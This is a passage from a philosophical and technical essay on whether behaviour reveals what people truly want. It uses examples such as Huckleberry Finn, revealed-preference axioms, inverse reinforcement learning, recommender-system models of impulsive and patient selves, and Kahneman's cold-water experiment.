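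This does not always favour self-denial. Watson points out that people value many activities only because they have an appetite for them, and that someone who got all their nourishment from tasteless capsules and never felt hungry would have lost something. Ruth may value her evenings precisely because the videos make her laugh. Guilt may also have nothing to do with a person's values. Someone who grew up hearing that divorce is wicked may feel guilty at the thought of it while seeing no justification for staying married. Ruth's regret at work might likewise be unrelated to her values, if she feels it only because her colleagues admire early risers.

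Watson concedes that valuing something is hard to distinguish from merely wanting it in behavioural terms, because valuing it partly consists in being disposed to pursue it. He also notes that a desire can colour a person's judgement while it lasts. At 11:40 Ruth may sincerely think the next video is worth watching, even though she thought otherwise at nine and will think otherwise again at breakfast. A system could allow for this by asking her at nine and at breakfast and ignoring what she says in between.

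Watson calls it "something of a fiction" that most people have a coherent plan of life, and he allows that a person's values may conflict in ways that nothing resolves. If Ruth values both ambition and an unhurried life, and has no further value that ranks them, the question of which is truly hers may have no answer for a model to predict.

### Acting better than one's judgement

Both accounts favor the part of a person that steps back and judges. Nomy Arpaly denies that this part is always the wiser one. In *Moral Worth* (2002), she discusses Huckleberry Finn, the boy in Mark Twain's novel who helps Jim escape from slavery. Huck, like everyone he knows, regards this as stealing from Jim's owner. He thinks it over, looks for an excuse not to turn Jim in, finds none, and resolves to turn him in because he believes it is right. When the chance comes, he can't do it, and he despises himself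 for his weakness.

Philosophers call acting against one's own best judgement *akrasia*, or weakness of will. Arpaly calls Huck's case "inverse akrasia", because he does the right thing by acting against a bad judgement. On her reading this is no accident, because during his weeks with Jim, Huck has constantly noticed signs that Jim is a person like himself, though he has never drawn that conclusion. His reluctance comes from a good reason that he can't state. She also describes a more familiar figure, a student who waves a copy of *Atlas Shrugged* and preaches selfishness, then loses sleep helping his classmates.

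The point also applies outside morality. *Rational Akrasia* (2009) quotes a passage from Nomy Arpaly's book *Unprincipled Virtue* in which she argues that when a person's best judgement is badly mistaken, following it can be significantly irrational, while acting against it would be only trivially so.

Clarke (2020), in *Huckleberry Finn's Conscience*, objects that the novel does not support her. In its last part Jim is a prisoner in a cabin, and Huck helps his friend Tom Sawyer drag out the rescue as a game. They hide a piece of a brass candlestick in Jim's food, which damages his teeth, and Huck is pleased with how well it worked. They also fill the cabin with rats, snakes and spiders. Clarke concludes that Huck probably never saw Jim as a person, and that he needed more conscious deliberation. After failing to turn Jim in, Huck had given up deliberating and decided to do whatever came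 handiest.

Jonathan Bennett had earlier used the same episode, in *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn*, to argue that sympathy can correct a bad morality. His essay also mentions a mother who keeps the doctor away out of sympathy for her sick, frightened baby, when she would do better to follow her judgement. Clarke adds that Huck's sympathies are partly products of the morality they are supposed to correct. For example, when Jim plans to free his children, Huck feels sorry for the man who owns them.

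Clarke's reading considerably weakens the example, but the possibility it illustrates remains. *Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2025) describes a similar case that isn't about morality. Ellie House, a BBC journalist, realised that she was bisexual after Netflix recommended more and more series with lesbian storylines or bisexual characters. If those recommendations reflected what she had been watching, her viewing was a better guide to her sexuality than her considered view of herself. Similarly, Ruth's late nights might be a reasonable response to having no free time, even if on Sunday she blames them on laziness.

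So neither Ruth's impulse nor her judgment of it automatically has authority. Someone has to ask what each is responding to. A friend who knows Ruth well may be able to work this out, but it is much harder to observe than her clicks or her answers.

### Wants that deprivation has shaped

In the fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. Jon Elster's book *Sour Grapes* (1983) made the fox a standard example of an *adaptive preference*, one that shifts to fit what a person can get. Elster meant a shift that happens without the person noticing. He distinguished it from deliberately training oneself to want less, as a Stoic might.

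Suppose that Ruth's grandmother wanted to be an engineer, that no college near her admitted women, and that after some years she came to find engineering dull. On a simple desire theory, she is now better off because she no longer has a frustrated ambition, even though the colleges still don't admit women. If satisfied wants were all that mattered, a government could do her as much good by letting her lose hope as by admitting her. This seems a serious objection to judging by satisfaction, and it applies equally to a recommender that people rate highly because they have stopped expecting anything better.

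Donald Bruckner's *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (2009) argues against dismissing every want that was shaped by what was available. In his view, many of these adaptive preferences are perfectly rational, and they differ from the fox's in that the person endorses them. Someone who moves to a small town for work and comes to love the hills has adapted in this way, but nobody would tell them that their love of the hills is not really theirs. Everyone's wants have causes they did not choose, so a rule that dismissed wants for having such causes would dismiss most of them.

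But the grandmother's endorsement may have adapted along with her ambition. If she learned early that modest wishes suit a woman, she will approve of having them. The history of a want therefore seems most useful as a reason to check it. One could offer her a place at a college, let her sit in on some lectures, and see whether she still finds engineering dull. If she does, her earlier lack of choice is a poor reason to overrule her now. If she is already eighty and no longer has time for a career, the check comes too late to be informative, and we may not know whether the want is her own.

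### Selves that disagree across time

A person may also endorse different things at different ages. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit describes a young nineteenth-century Russian nobleman who will inherit vast estates. He is a socialist and plans to give the land to the peasants, but he fears that his ideals will fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that only his wife can revoke, and he makes her promise not to revoke it even if he later asks her to. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as no longer existing. In middle age, he asks her to revoke the document.

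His request could pass every test so far, since he may have thought it over, know all the facts and fully endorse his new outlook. Many readers still feel that his wife should keep her promise, probably partly because they sympathise with the peasants. If a young miser had made his wife promise to refuse every later request to give money away, few people would want her to keep that promise once he had become a generous old man. The case shows that a person's later reflection doesn't always override their earlier reflection, but it gives no general reason to favour the earlier self.

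The nobleman knows what he fears becoming, but L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) is about choices where people can't know what they would become. Paul argues that people can't rationally decide whether to have a first child by imagining how much they would like being parents, because only having a child can teach them what that is like, and it may also change what they care about most. She suggests that they could instead ask whether they want to discover what that life would be like and who they would become.

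Richard Pettigrew thinks ordinary decision theory can handle choices such as whether to have a child. Brown cites him for the view that someone making that choice can rationally look at how parenthood has turned out for people with similar lives and personalities. The first section used much the same method to predict, from a table of ratings, that Ruth would like a climbing video. The method could forecast how a later Ruth would feel, but it leaves open how much those feelings should count now.

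Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) proposes to treat the past, present and future selves rather like the members of a group. Each self gives each option a value, each value gets a weight, and the best option is the one with the highest weighted total. Suppose Ruth can keep her present job with its free evenings (option A) or spend three years training to restore bridges (option B). A is worth 10 to her present self and 3 to her future self. B is worth 4 and 9. If *w* is the future self's weight and 1 − *w* the present self's, then

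A = 10(1 − *w*) + 3*w* = 10 − 7*w*

B = 4(1 − *w*) + 9*w* = 4 + 5*w*

A and B score the same when 6 = 12*w*, so A scores higher if the future self's weight, *w*, is below one half, and B scores higher if it is above.

| Weight of the future self | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 8.6 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| 0.8 | 4.4 | 8.0 |

Adding a past self can change the result. With weights of 0.6 for the present and 0.4 for the future, A wins by 7.2 to 6.0. Suppose that at twenty Ruth dreamed of bridges and would have given A a 1 and B a 9. If that younger self gets a weight of 0.2, leaving 0.5 for the present and 0.3 for the future, B wins by 6.5 to 6.1.

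The numbers must also be on a common scale. If the future Ruth feels everything twice as intensely, her 3 and 9 should be 6 and 18, and the point at which B overtakes A falls from one half to one third. Comparing intensities between two selves is hard, much as it is between two people.

Behavioural data cannot determine how much weight a person gives her future self, or how much she should give it. If Ruth chooses A over B, she may care little about her future self, or she may care a great deal and have misjudged what that self will want. She may also have meant to choose B and lost her nerve. Even a perfect record of the weight she acts on would not show whether it is the right one. People who neglect their old age, for example, give little weight to their later selves, who then complain about having been given so little.

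The problem is worse when the choice itself changes what the person will later value. Perhaps keeping the job would lead Ruth to give A an 8 and B a 3, while the training would lead her to give A a 3 and B a 9. She would then endorse whichever she had chosen. If a system had steered her towards either one, her later approval would be sincere, but it would not show that the other life would have been worse.

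### What a feed learns about second-order desires

Brown applies Frankfurt's idea to social media. He argues that authenticity includes both *volitional alignment*, which means acting on desires one reflectively endorses, and self-understanding. He claims that recommenders work against volitional alignment by design, because they learn from behaviour that is a poor guide to second-order desires. A twelve-second pause on a video, like the log of Ruth's evenings, has many possible explanations, from enjoyment to hate-watching.

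He reproduces a simplified formula of the kind platforms use to rank posts. It adds the probability that the user will like the post, 3 times the probability of a comment, 10 times that of a share and 4 times the expected viewing time. It subtracts 6 times the probability that the post comes from a fake account, 7 times the probability that it is low-quality news and 10 times the probability that it is clickbait. The penalties keep engagement from being the only factor in the ranking, but they are the same for everyone, and no term represents whether a particular user wants to be someone who watches such things.

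The argument is right about clicks and viewing time, but Brown goes too far in concluding that nobody can infer second-order desires from behavioural data. He himself cites an experiment by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song in which 78 per cent of participants set binding limits on their own screen time and kept using them until the experiment ended, without being paid to. Setting a limit is also behaviour, and one would expect it from an unwilling addict but not from a willing one. The problem may have less to do with behaviour itself than with which behaviour a platform records and rewards.

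It is also unclear why a feed should serve second-order desires. Brown describes them as the desires we reflectively endorse, but Frankfurt allowed them to be thoughtless. Someone might want to enjoy documentaries about the Renaissance because their friends do, and a feed that acted on that desire would make their evening worse. Brown partly answers this objection by suggesting that second-order desires should derive from a vision of what would make that particular person flourish. This is more plausible, but it makes flourishing the standard and treats second-order desires only as evidence of what would help the person flourish.

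He proposes surveys, a choice of outside services to rank the feed, and recommenders that users can talk to. He concedes that many users see no value in the controls that platforms already offer, though he notes that this finding doesn't cover more ambitious controls. He also acknowledges that control could get in the way of self-understanding. If Spotify had always asked House what she wanted to hear, it would probably never have suggested the playlist it described as "sapphic". He suggests that a system could tell users which group's tastes theirs resemble and ask whether they want more of the same.

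That requires honest explanations. Brown imagines Farah, who thinks of herself as a progressive Muslim and sees posts aimed at conservative Muslim women. She concludes from them that she behaves like a conservative, and starts avoiding her relatives. The recommender actually picked the posts because she lives in Whitechapel, a part of London with many Muslim residents.

The philosopher Casey Doyle objects to relying on such systems even when they are accurate. The systems generalise from groups, and Doyle thinks that it is up to each of us what we believe, want and intend, and that we stop making up our own minds if we simply accept a machine's answer. Brown replies that the objection applies only to people who defer without reflection, whereas House treated her recommendations as raising a question, which she answered herself.

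### Recording the reasons behind a want

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) takes up a problem closer to Watson's, which is that a ranking of A above B doesn't include the reason for it. If someone puts their career before their relationships, the ranking is the same whether the cause is ambition or pressure from others. The same is true of clicks and of the comparisons between answers that developers use to train language models. Economists and philosophers have tried to solve this by excluding preferences formed in ignorance or addiction, but Edelman and colleagues reply that deciding what to exclude takes a judgement about the good that can't be derived from preferences.

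In their view, writing values down in plain language does not solve the problem. For example, a student might ask a chatbot whose instructions include "be helpful" for the answers to a take-home exam. Giving the answers would help the student pass, while refusing would help them learn, and the instruction doesn't specify which kind of help to give.

They propose "thick" models of value, which restrict what can count as a value and represent how values support one another. In one version, by Klingefjord and colleagues, a value is a criterion a person pays attention to when choosing and that is not merely a means to something else. If a user asked about "healthy living", an assistant built this way would find out whether they care about vitality and joy in movement or about living as long as possible.

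Klingefjord and colleagues tried the method by having a language model interview people. One question was how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl considering an abortion. Some participants began with an answer like "Don't do it, as it says in the Bible". On reflection, they turned out to be paying attention to things like whether she could talk to mentors with more life experience. Participants then judged whether someone becomes wiser by moving from one value to another in a given situation, and the researchers combined these judgements into a "moral graph" showing which values people considered wiser. According to Edelman and colleagues, 89 per cent of a representative sample of Americans agreed that the process and its output were fair, even if their own value did not win.

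That is impressive agreement on a divisive subject, but it concerns fairness, and people can think an election fair without thinking that it revealed what is good for them. The interview may also have helped to create the values it recorded, since a participant who moves from a blunt verdict to a gentle consideration does so while talking with a language model. Edelman and colleagues themselves warn that in long conversations it gets harder to tell what users want from suggestions they have merely accepted. They describe thick models as still mostly theoretical, and leave open how to tell real moral assistance from subtle manipulation.

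Their models also depend on a contestable view of what a value is. They want to separate values from "tastes, fleeting fads, addictions", but Watson argued, using food as his example, that people can value a life partly for its appetites. A model that classed Ruth's laughter as a taste might leave out the best thing about her evenings. Defenders can answer that someone has to choose a criterion anyway, and that people can at least inspect a choice written into the model.

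Huck would be a hard case for the interview. If someone had asked for his reasons, he would have talked about Miss Watson's property. If Arpaly is right, Huck was attending to Jim on the raft and did not know that this was a reason.

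## Formal results: what behaviour can and cannot reveal about preferences

A record of what Huck did on the raft would not reveal what he noticed there. In 1938 the American economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences in terms of choice, which, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, was meant to remove all reference to mental states. Someone who chose tea over coffee would then prefer tea by definition, whatever they thought or felt.

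### Samuelson's consistency condition

A person's choices must still be consistent before anyone can describe them as a preference. Samuelson's condition, the *weak axiom of revealed preference*, is that a person who buys one basket of goods when they could have afforded another must never buy the second when they can afford the first. Suppose Ruth's colleague Martin spends £12 a week on cake and fruit at the canteen.

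| | Price of a cake | Price of a piece of fruit | What Martin buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | £2 | £1 | 4 cakes, 4 pieces of fruit |
| Week 2 | £1 | £2 | 2 cakes, 5 pieces of fruit |

In week 1, Martin could have bought the week 2 basket for £9, but he bought four cakes and four pieces of fruit instead. In week 2, he could have bought four of each again for exactly £12, but he didn't, so he broke the condition. If he had bought six cakes and three pieces of fruit in week 2, he would have met it, because that basket would have cost £15 in week 1, which was more than he could afford.

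The weak axiom applies to only two baskets at a time, so it doesn't rule out every cycle of choices. Martin might take cake when offered cake or fruit, fruit when offered fruit or yoghurt, and yoghurt when offered yoghurt or cake. No two of these choices contradict each other, but no ranking of the three desserts could produce them all. The *strong* axiom rules out cycles of any length. The encyclopedia article *Revealed Preference* credits Hendrik Houthakker with the result that a pattern of demand satisfies the strong axiom exactly when some ranking could have produced it. In *The Theory of Weak Revealed Preference* (2019), Aguiar, Hjertstrand and Serrano model people who satisfy only the weak axiom by giving each pair of options its own "local" utility function. They show that the standard methods of recovering preferences and judging welfare may provide too little information about such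 people.

### Sen's objection

Meeting the strong axiom shows only that Martin chooses *as if* he were following a ranking, not that whatever ranks higher is better for him. The economist Amartya Sen objected to equating the two in "Rational Fools" (1977), in a passage that *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006) reproduces. He complains that economists give a person one ordering and expect it to reflect the person's interests, represent their welfare, summarise what they think should be done, and describe what they do. Sen writes that someone with no use for these distinctions "must be a bit of a fool".

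Suppose Ruth's sister phones in tears at half past ten and they talk until one. Ruth does what she thinks she should and is worse off for it the next day. A phone that records only when she put it down would rank "up until one" above "asleep by eleven", just as it does after an evening of videos.

Sen had already examined the approach in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973). In his later example, a guest politely leaves the last apple in the bowl, but would have taken it if there had been another beside it. Her choices break Samuelson's condition, although there is nothing wrong with them. An economist can make them consistent by describing one option as "taking the last apple", but only after learning a fact about her mind, that she cares about manners.

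Gul and Pesendorfer, whom Hausman (2012) quotes and criticises, hold that in the standard approach "utility maximization" and "choice" are synonyms. If so, saying that Ruth maximised her utility by watching until one only repeats that she watched until one. Most economists have not followed Samuelson this far. They generally treat a preference as a state of mind and choices as evidence of it, so they need a way to infer the preference from the choices.

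### One slice of cake, three explanations

AI researchers call a version of this task *inverse reinforcement learning*: working out what someone is after by watching what they do. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide the causes of behaviour in two. A *reward function R* assigns every action in every situation a number between −1 and 1, according to how much the person wants it. A *planner p* turns wants into actions, and includes all the person's skill, haste, forgetfulness and bias. The result is the person's *policy* π, which specifies what they do in each situation:

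*p*(*R*) = π

The observer sees only π and has to work out both *p* and *R*. This is like knowing that two numbers add up to ten and having to say what they are.

Suppose that Martin now orders cake every day, although the canteen also has fruit.

| Explanation | Reward for cake | Reward for fruit | How he plans | What he orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He wants cake and plans well | 1 | 0 | Picks the highest reward | Cake |
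| He wants to avoid cake and plans perversely | −1 | 0 | Picks the lowest reward | Cake |
| He wants nothing and acts from habit | 0 | 0 | Orders cake regardless | Cake |

All three fit his behaviour perfectly. An assistant that believed the first would save him a slice, one that believed the second would steer him away from the counter, and one that believed the third would have no reason to do either.

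Armstrong and Mindermann show how to construct these three explanations for any policy. They also prove that for every reward function and every policy, there is a planner that maps the reward function to the policy. Their proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces that policy. Martin's orders are therefore compatible with his wanting cake, hating cake, or caring only about learning the trombone.

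They distinguish this from two more familiar ambiguities. One is harmless, because doubling all of Martin's rewards would change neither his best choice nor the order of his preferences. The other can be resolved by observing more choices. If he has only ever been offered cake or fruit, we can't tell how he feels about soup, but we can find out by offering it to him. Offering him new choices doesn't settle whether he plans well or perversely, because either explanation can fit whatever he does next.

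An assistant that knows nothing about the planner also can't rule out a bad result. Its *regret* is the difference between the best result available and the one it gets. Rewards run from −1 to 1, so with two desserts the largest possible regret is 2. An assistant that always serves cake has a regret of 2 if Martin values cake at −1 and fruit at 1. If it tosses a coin instead, its expected regret in that case is 1, and no other rule has a lower worst-case expected regret. A general theorem that Armstrong and Mindermann take from Everitt and colleagues shows that any policy's worst-case regret is at least half the largest regret possible.

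### Why a perfect forecast does not help

More data would not show which of the three explanations is right. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the whole policy, including what Martin would order at any price, in any mood and in any company. Such an observer would correctly predict every choice held back for a test, but this doesn't favour any of the explanations, because they all agree about those choices.

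Asking Martin doesn't avoid the problem, because his answer is also behaviour. If he says "I wish I could stop", a perverse planner could have made him say the opposite of what he wants. Likewise, unless people plan sensibly when they set limits, a binding limit on screen time isn't evidence that they want to use their phones less.

### Why simplicity does not choose

Perverse planning seems contrived, and scientists usually reject contrived explanations by preferring the simplest one that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation or a policy by the length of the shortest computer program that writes out a full description of it. Any explanation of Martin contains his whole policy, because applying the planner to the reward function produces it. The shortest program for an explanation therefore can't be much shorter than the shortest program for his policy alone.

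The habit explanation consists of only that program and an instruction to ignore what he wants. The explanation that he wants whatever he does consists of the program, an instruction to reward each action it produces, and an instruction to pick the action with the highest reward. Both are therefore about as short as an explanation can be, and the perverse explanation adds only two minus signs.

A realistic account might be that Martin likes cake, would rather weigh less, and gives in when he is tired. It would have to specify how much each weakness distorts each choice. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A complete account would need the size of that effect for each person and product, and the reason it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture,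 but do not prove, that a realistic account is always more complex than the three simple ones. Even if the conjecture is false, reversing both signs in the realistic account produces another that fits equally well and is almost the same length, but in which Martin wants the opposite of everything.

These results assume a "reasonable" programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the true explanation is a single character, but they would have to know the explanation first. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't solve the problem. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex doesn't solve it either, since one could explain half of Martin's choices by habit and the other half by his wanting whatever he does.

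A more promising reply is that people are similar, so a single planner should fit everyone even though their wants differ. This would rule out explaining behaviour as pure habit, because a planner that always orders cake can't explain someone who always orders soup. But it would still allow that everyone wants exactly what they choose, or that everyone wants the opposite.

### Assumptions that would settle it

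In everyday life, people easily reject the idea that Martin hates cake and orders it because he plans perversely. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people share beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. They call these beliefs *normative assumptions* and argue that observation alone can't supply them. They compare the result to David Hume's point that no description of how things are implies how they ought to be without a further premise.

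The preferences we infer from behaviour depend on what we assume about how people choose. A common assumption is that people are "noisily rational", meaning that the probability of an action is proportional to *e* raised to the power of its value. Suppose Martin orders cake on nine days out of ten and fruit on the tenth. Then *e* to the power of (value of cake − value of fruit) must equal 9, so he values cake about 2.2 more than fruit. But suppose he also says every morning that he is trying to give up cake. If we assume instead that people are honest about such things, we infer that he prefers fruit and that he fails to get what he wants when he orders cake.

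Some researchers assume that people have a particular weakness, such as giving too much weight to the near future, and estimate its strength together with the person's preferences. In 2019, Rohin Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner too, using simulated agents. In one approach, they started with a planner that is close to rational and adjusted it to fit the behaviour. In another, they learned how an agent plans in tasks where its goal was already known, then assumed that it plans the same way in other tasks. For example, we could pay Martin to solve mazes and learn how he plans. But he might plan well in mazes and badly around cake, so the second approach avoids the theorem's difficulty only by relying on an assumption that is easier to state but still open to doubt.

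Examining how a person reaches a decision might also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob with a hand that almost certainly beats his, and she calls instead of folding. She may be calling because she wants his money and has worked out the odds from the cards, or because she wants to flatter him by letting him win and has concluded from his confident manner that he holds the stronger hand. If Alice were a computer program, we could read the code to see whether it uses the cards or Bob's manner, provided that the labels in the code mean what they seem to mean. Nobody can yet read a human brain this way.

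### A model with two selves

Economists usually address this problem by modelling a person as two selves and treating the preferences of one as the person's real interests. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models a user as an impulsive "system 1" and a patient, forward-looking "system 2". The platform in the model aims only to make users happy, but it can observe only how long they stay. It is like a host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips but cannot tell whether the guest wants a refill or hopes someone will take the bowl away.

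The model needs four quantities:

- *v* is the average value of a video to Ruth's patient self while that self still wants videos.
- *W* is the value of what she could be doing instead, such as sleeping.
- *q* is the probability, after each video, that her patient self wants another.
- *p* is the probability that a video grips her impulsive self, so that she goes on to the next without deciding to.

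Let *N* be the average number of videos her patient self wants. She watches one, and with probability *q* she is back where she started, so *N* = 1 + *qN*, which gives *N* = 1/(1 − *q*). Each of these videos is worth *v* − *W* more to her than the alternative.

Once her patient self has had enough, she can leave only when a video fails to grip her. Let *M* be the average number of extra videos. With probability *p* she watches one more and is in the same position again, so *M* = *p*(1 + *M*), which gives *M* = *p*/(1 − *p*). The extra videos have no value for her patient self, and each costs her *W*. Adding the two phases together gives

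expected utility = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

expected session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

Her patient self foresees all this. If the utility would be negative, she doesn't open the app, and both quantities are zero. With *v* = 1.5, *W* = 1 and *q* = 0.9, the results are:

| *p* | Session length | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 5/6 | 15 | 0 |
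| 0.9 | 0 (she stays away) | 0 (it would be −4 if she came) |

As the videos become more gripping, Ruth's sessions get longer and she gets less out of them. The platform would see her sessions grow steadily from 10 videos to 15, and then she would quit. Kleinberg and colleagues offer this as an explanation of why heavy users sometimes go "cold turkey".

Now suppose that nothing grips her impulsive self, so *p* = 0, but the videos hold her patient self's interest for longer, with *q* = 13/14. The average session is again 14 videos, but the utility is 0.5 × 14 = 7 instead of 1. The platform can't determine from the average length alone which of these two situations Ruth is in.

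The full distribution of session lengths would help in this comparison, because about 7 per cent of sessions would end after one video in the happier case and only 2 per cent in the other. But it doesn't help in general, because swapping the values of *p* and *q* leaves the probability of every session length unchanged. If *v* is 3, a user with *q* = 0.9 and *p* = 0.8 gets a utility of 16, while one with *q* = 0.8 and *p* = 0.9 gets 1. Even the best possible forecast of both users' session lengths would not show which of them was better off.

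Session length can be a poor guide to utility even when the user has no impulsive self. Ruth might watch short videos on fixing a dripping tap (*v* = 2, *q* = 0.8), seeing 5 on average for a utility of 5. With a padded series on the same repair (*v* = 1.2, *q* = 0.95), she would watch 20 on average for a utility of 4. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever the most engaging content is worse for the user than the best content available, the most engaging content is either more gripping than the best, or longer-lasting and less valuable per item. If no content is very gripping and all of it is about equally valuable, maximising session length does users little harm.

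Removing everything that grips people can also be a mistake. Suppose more gripping videos are also somewhat better, so that *v* = 1.5 + 0.4*p*, with *q* still 0.9 and *W* 1. Utility is then 5 at *p* = 0, peaks at 6 when *p* = 0.5, and falls to 4.2 at *p* = 0.8. Ruth's funniest videos may well be both more gripping and better.

### The patient self as the criterion

All of these utilities reflect the preferences of the patient self, which Kleinberg and colleagues explicitly treat as the person's "actual" ones. The model therefore provides no evidence that the patient self is right, and its results depend on this choice. Suppose we also count the pleasure that Ruth's impulsive self gets from the extra videos, worth 1.25 each on average. At *p* = 0.8 she watches 4 extra videos, each now worth 0.25 more than sleep, so her total becomes 5 + 4 × 0.25 = 6. That is more than the 5 she gets at *p*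 = 0, so the more gripping feed is now better for her, although her behaviour is the same as before.

Given their assumption, Kleinberg and colleagues suggest several ways to learn more about users. A platform could ask people how long they mean to stay. If Ruth means to watch 10 videos and watches 14, the 4 extra give *p*/(1 − *p*) = 4, so *p* = 0.8. The platform could also check whether people are more or less satisfied after long sessions, or whether some users leave altogether while the rest stay longer. Or it could insert breaks. If many people leave at a break, their patient selves had probably finished already. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that interpreting design changes this way depends on the designer's intuition about how a change affects people, which can't come from the data alone. Relying on the survey also means assuming that the self who answers it can be trusted.

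### Return visits as evidence

Closing an app takes effort when the next video has already begun, so returning a week later looks more like a decision than continuing to watch does. *System-2 Recommenders*, by Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues, therefore estimates what people value using the timing of their return visits rather than their behaviour during a visit.

They use a *Hawkes process*, a statistical model in which each event temporarily makes further events more likely. Seismologists use such models for aftershocks. Here, the events are visits, and Ruth's rate of visiting at a given moment is

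μ + the sum, over all her past visits, of [α₁β₁*e*^(−β₁*s*) + α₂β₂*e*^(−β₂*s*)]

where *s* is the time since the visit in question and μ is the rate at which she would come anyway. Each past visit has an impulsive effect, marked 1, and an effect due to its usefulness, marked 2. The αs are the average numbers of further visits that each effect triggers directly, and they depend on what she watched. The βs determine how fast the effects fade. In the researchers' simulations, β₁ is usually 4 and β₂ is 1, so after one unit of time the impulsive effect has fallen to about 2 per cent of its initial strength and the other to 37 per cent.

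Agarwal and colleagues prove that enough data will separate the two effects if four conditions hold. The effects must fade at different speeds. The content must vary enough to show what Ruth responds to. For at least one short interval, the feed must stay the same whenever she arrives. Finally, what the platform shows her must not depend on when she visited before. Many real recommenders would violate this last condition because they use recent visits to decide what to show next.

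In tests on simulated users, the estimates became more accurate with more data, but were poor when the two effects faded equally fast. When what gripped a user was even slightly opposed to what was useful to them, ranking by a mixture of the two was only about half as useful as ranking by the estimated useful part. The researchers generated these users from their own model, so the tests show that the method works if people behave as the model assumes.

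The mathematics separates a fast effect from a slow one, but the idea that the slow one reflects what is good for the user is an assumption. Agarwal and colleagues cite evidence that usefulness and long-term return tend to go together, and they explicitly leave out long-term addiction, which may bring a smoker back to the same shop every day for forty years. The method would also tend to undervalue a video that teaches Ruth to fix her tap properly if it left her with no reason to return.

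### Welfare without a true preference

Some economists have tried to avoid deciding which self is the real one. In "Beyond Revealed Preference" (2009), Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel call one option unambiguously better than another if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. They apply this test across different *ancillary conditions*, circumstances such as the time of day or the order of dishes on a counter that may affect a choice but that the economist doesn't regard as part of what is chosen.

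Suppose Martin takes cake when it is at the front of the counter and fruit when fruit is at the front, and never takes soup. By Bernheim and Rangel's test, cake and fruit are then both better for him than soup, but neither is better than the other. Similarly, Ruth chooses sleep when she plans her evening at nine and a video when she is in bed at eleven. The test would not rank sleep against the video, though it could still show that both are better for her than doing her accounts.

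The test also works for Martin's circle of cake, fruit and yoghurt. Suppose he takes cake when all three are available. He then never takes fruit when he could have cake, or yoghurt when he could have fruit, so cake is unambiguously better than fruit, and fruit than yoghurt. But in the three-way choice he takes cake when he could have yoghurt, so yoghurt is not unambiguously better than cake. Bernheim and Rangel prove that their relation never contains a circle.

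This caution leaves economists with no advice to give when a person's choices conflict, which is when Ruth would want it. Bernheim and Rangel therefore allow economists to disregard some choices, for example when there is evidence that the person misunderstood the options. If they disregard Ruth's choices after eleven, the remaining choices favour sleep. This is reasonable if she had misread the clock. But if they disregard those choices only because she was tired and tempted, they have sided with her patient self after all.

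Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden criticise the search for a hidden true preference in "Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent" (2016). They argue that many behavioural economists picture a human being as a perfectly rational agent inside a psychological shell that causes mistakes. On this view, removing the mistakes would leave the inner agent's consistent preferences. Infante and colleagues find no psychological theory of how such an agent would work or why its preferences would be consistent.

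Martin's choice at the canteen counter depends on which dish is at the front. On the usual picture, at least one of his choices must be an error, even if he has no false beliefs about either dish and has made no mistake in reasoning. The nearer dish may simply look more appetising. Even with perfect attention, unlimited memory and complete self-control, he might still want cake on some days and fruit on others, depending on the display.

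Bernheim and Rangel can largely accept this criticism, because they leave cake and fruit unranked. It is more serious for Kleinberg and colleagues if we treat their patient self as a real person inside Ruth rather than a simplification. But the criticism has limits, because we can explain why someone who drinks bleach believing it is water has made a mistake without assuming an inner rational agent.

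Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem is consistent with Martin having a definite preference between cake and fruit that no observer could identify from his behaviour. If Infante and colleagues are right about the counter, he has no definite preference between them. In that case, a model that predicts he will choose whichever is at the front has missed nothing about which he prefers.

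## Experiments on experience and memory

Kleinberg and colleagues had to assume that Ruth's patient self was the one to serve. Psychologists can't avoid that assumption, but they can ask people how they feel during an experience and again afterward. If the two answers always agreed, it would matter less which one a system used. Kahneman and others have studied this mostly with pain, which is easy to produce in small doses and nearly everyone wants less of.

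### The cold-water experiment

*When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues, 1993) describes an experiment that paid 32 male students $10 each to put their hands in cold water. In the short trial, a student kept one hand in water at 14 °C for 60 seconds. In the long trial, he did the same with the other hand, then kept it in for another 30 seconds while hidden pumps warmed the water by about one degree. The warmer water was still unpleasant but less painful for most. The researchers varied which trial came first. Throughout both trials, students turned a dial to rate their discomfort from 0 to 14. The average rating at 60 seconds was about 8.4 in both trials, and it fell by 2.65 during the long trial's extra 30 seconds.

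The students expected a third trial and had to choose which of the first two to repeat. Of the 32 students, 22 chose the long one. None would have chosen it if they had all been trying to minimise their pain. The researchers repeated the experiment without the dial, in case it had drawn attention to the ending, and 24 of 37 participants chose the long trial.

Of the 32 students, 17 knew that the long trial had lasted longer, nine noticed no difference, and six thought it had been shorter. Yet on average the students said that the long trial had caused less discomfort overall, although it contained everything in the short trial and 30 seconds more. This seems to be because of how it ended. Of the 21 students whose discomfort fell by at least two points at the end, 17 chose the long trial, compared with 5 of the other 11.

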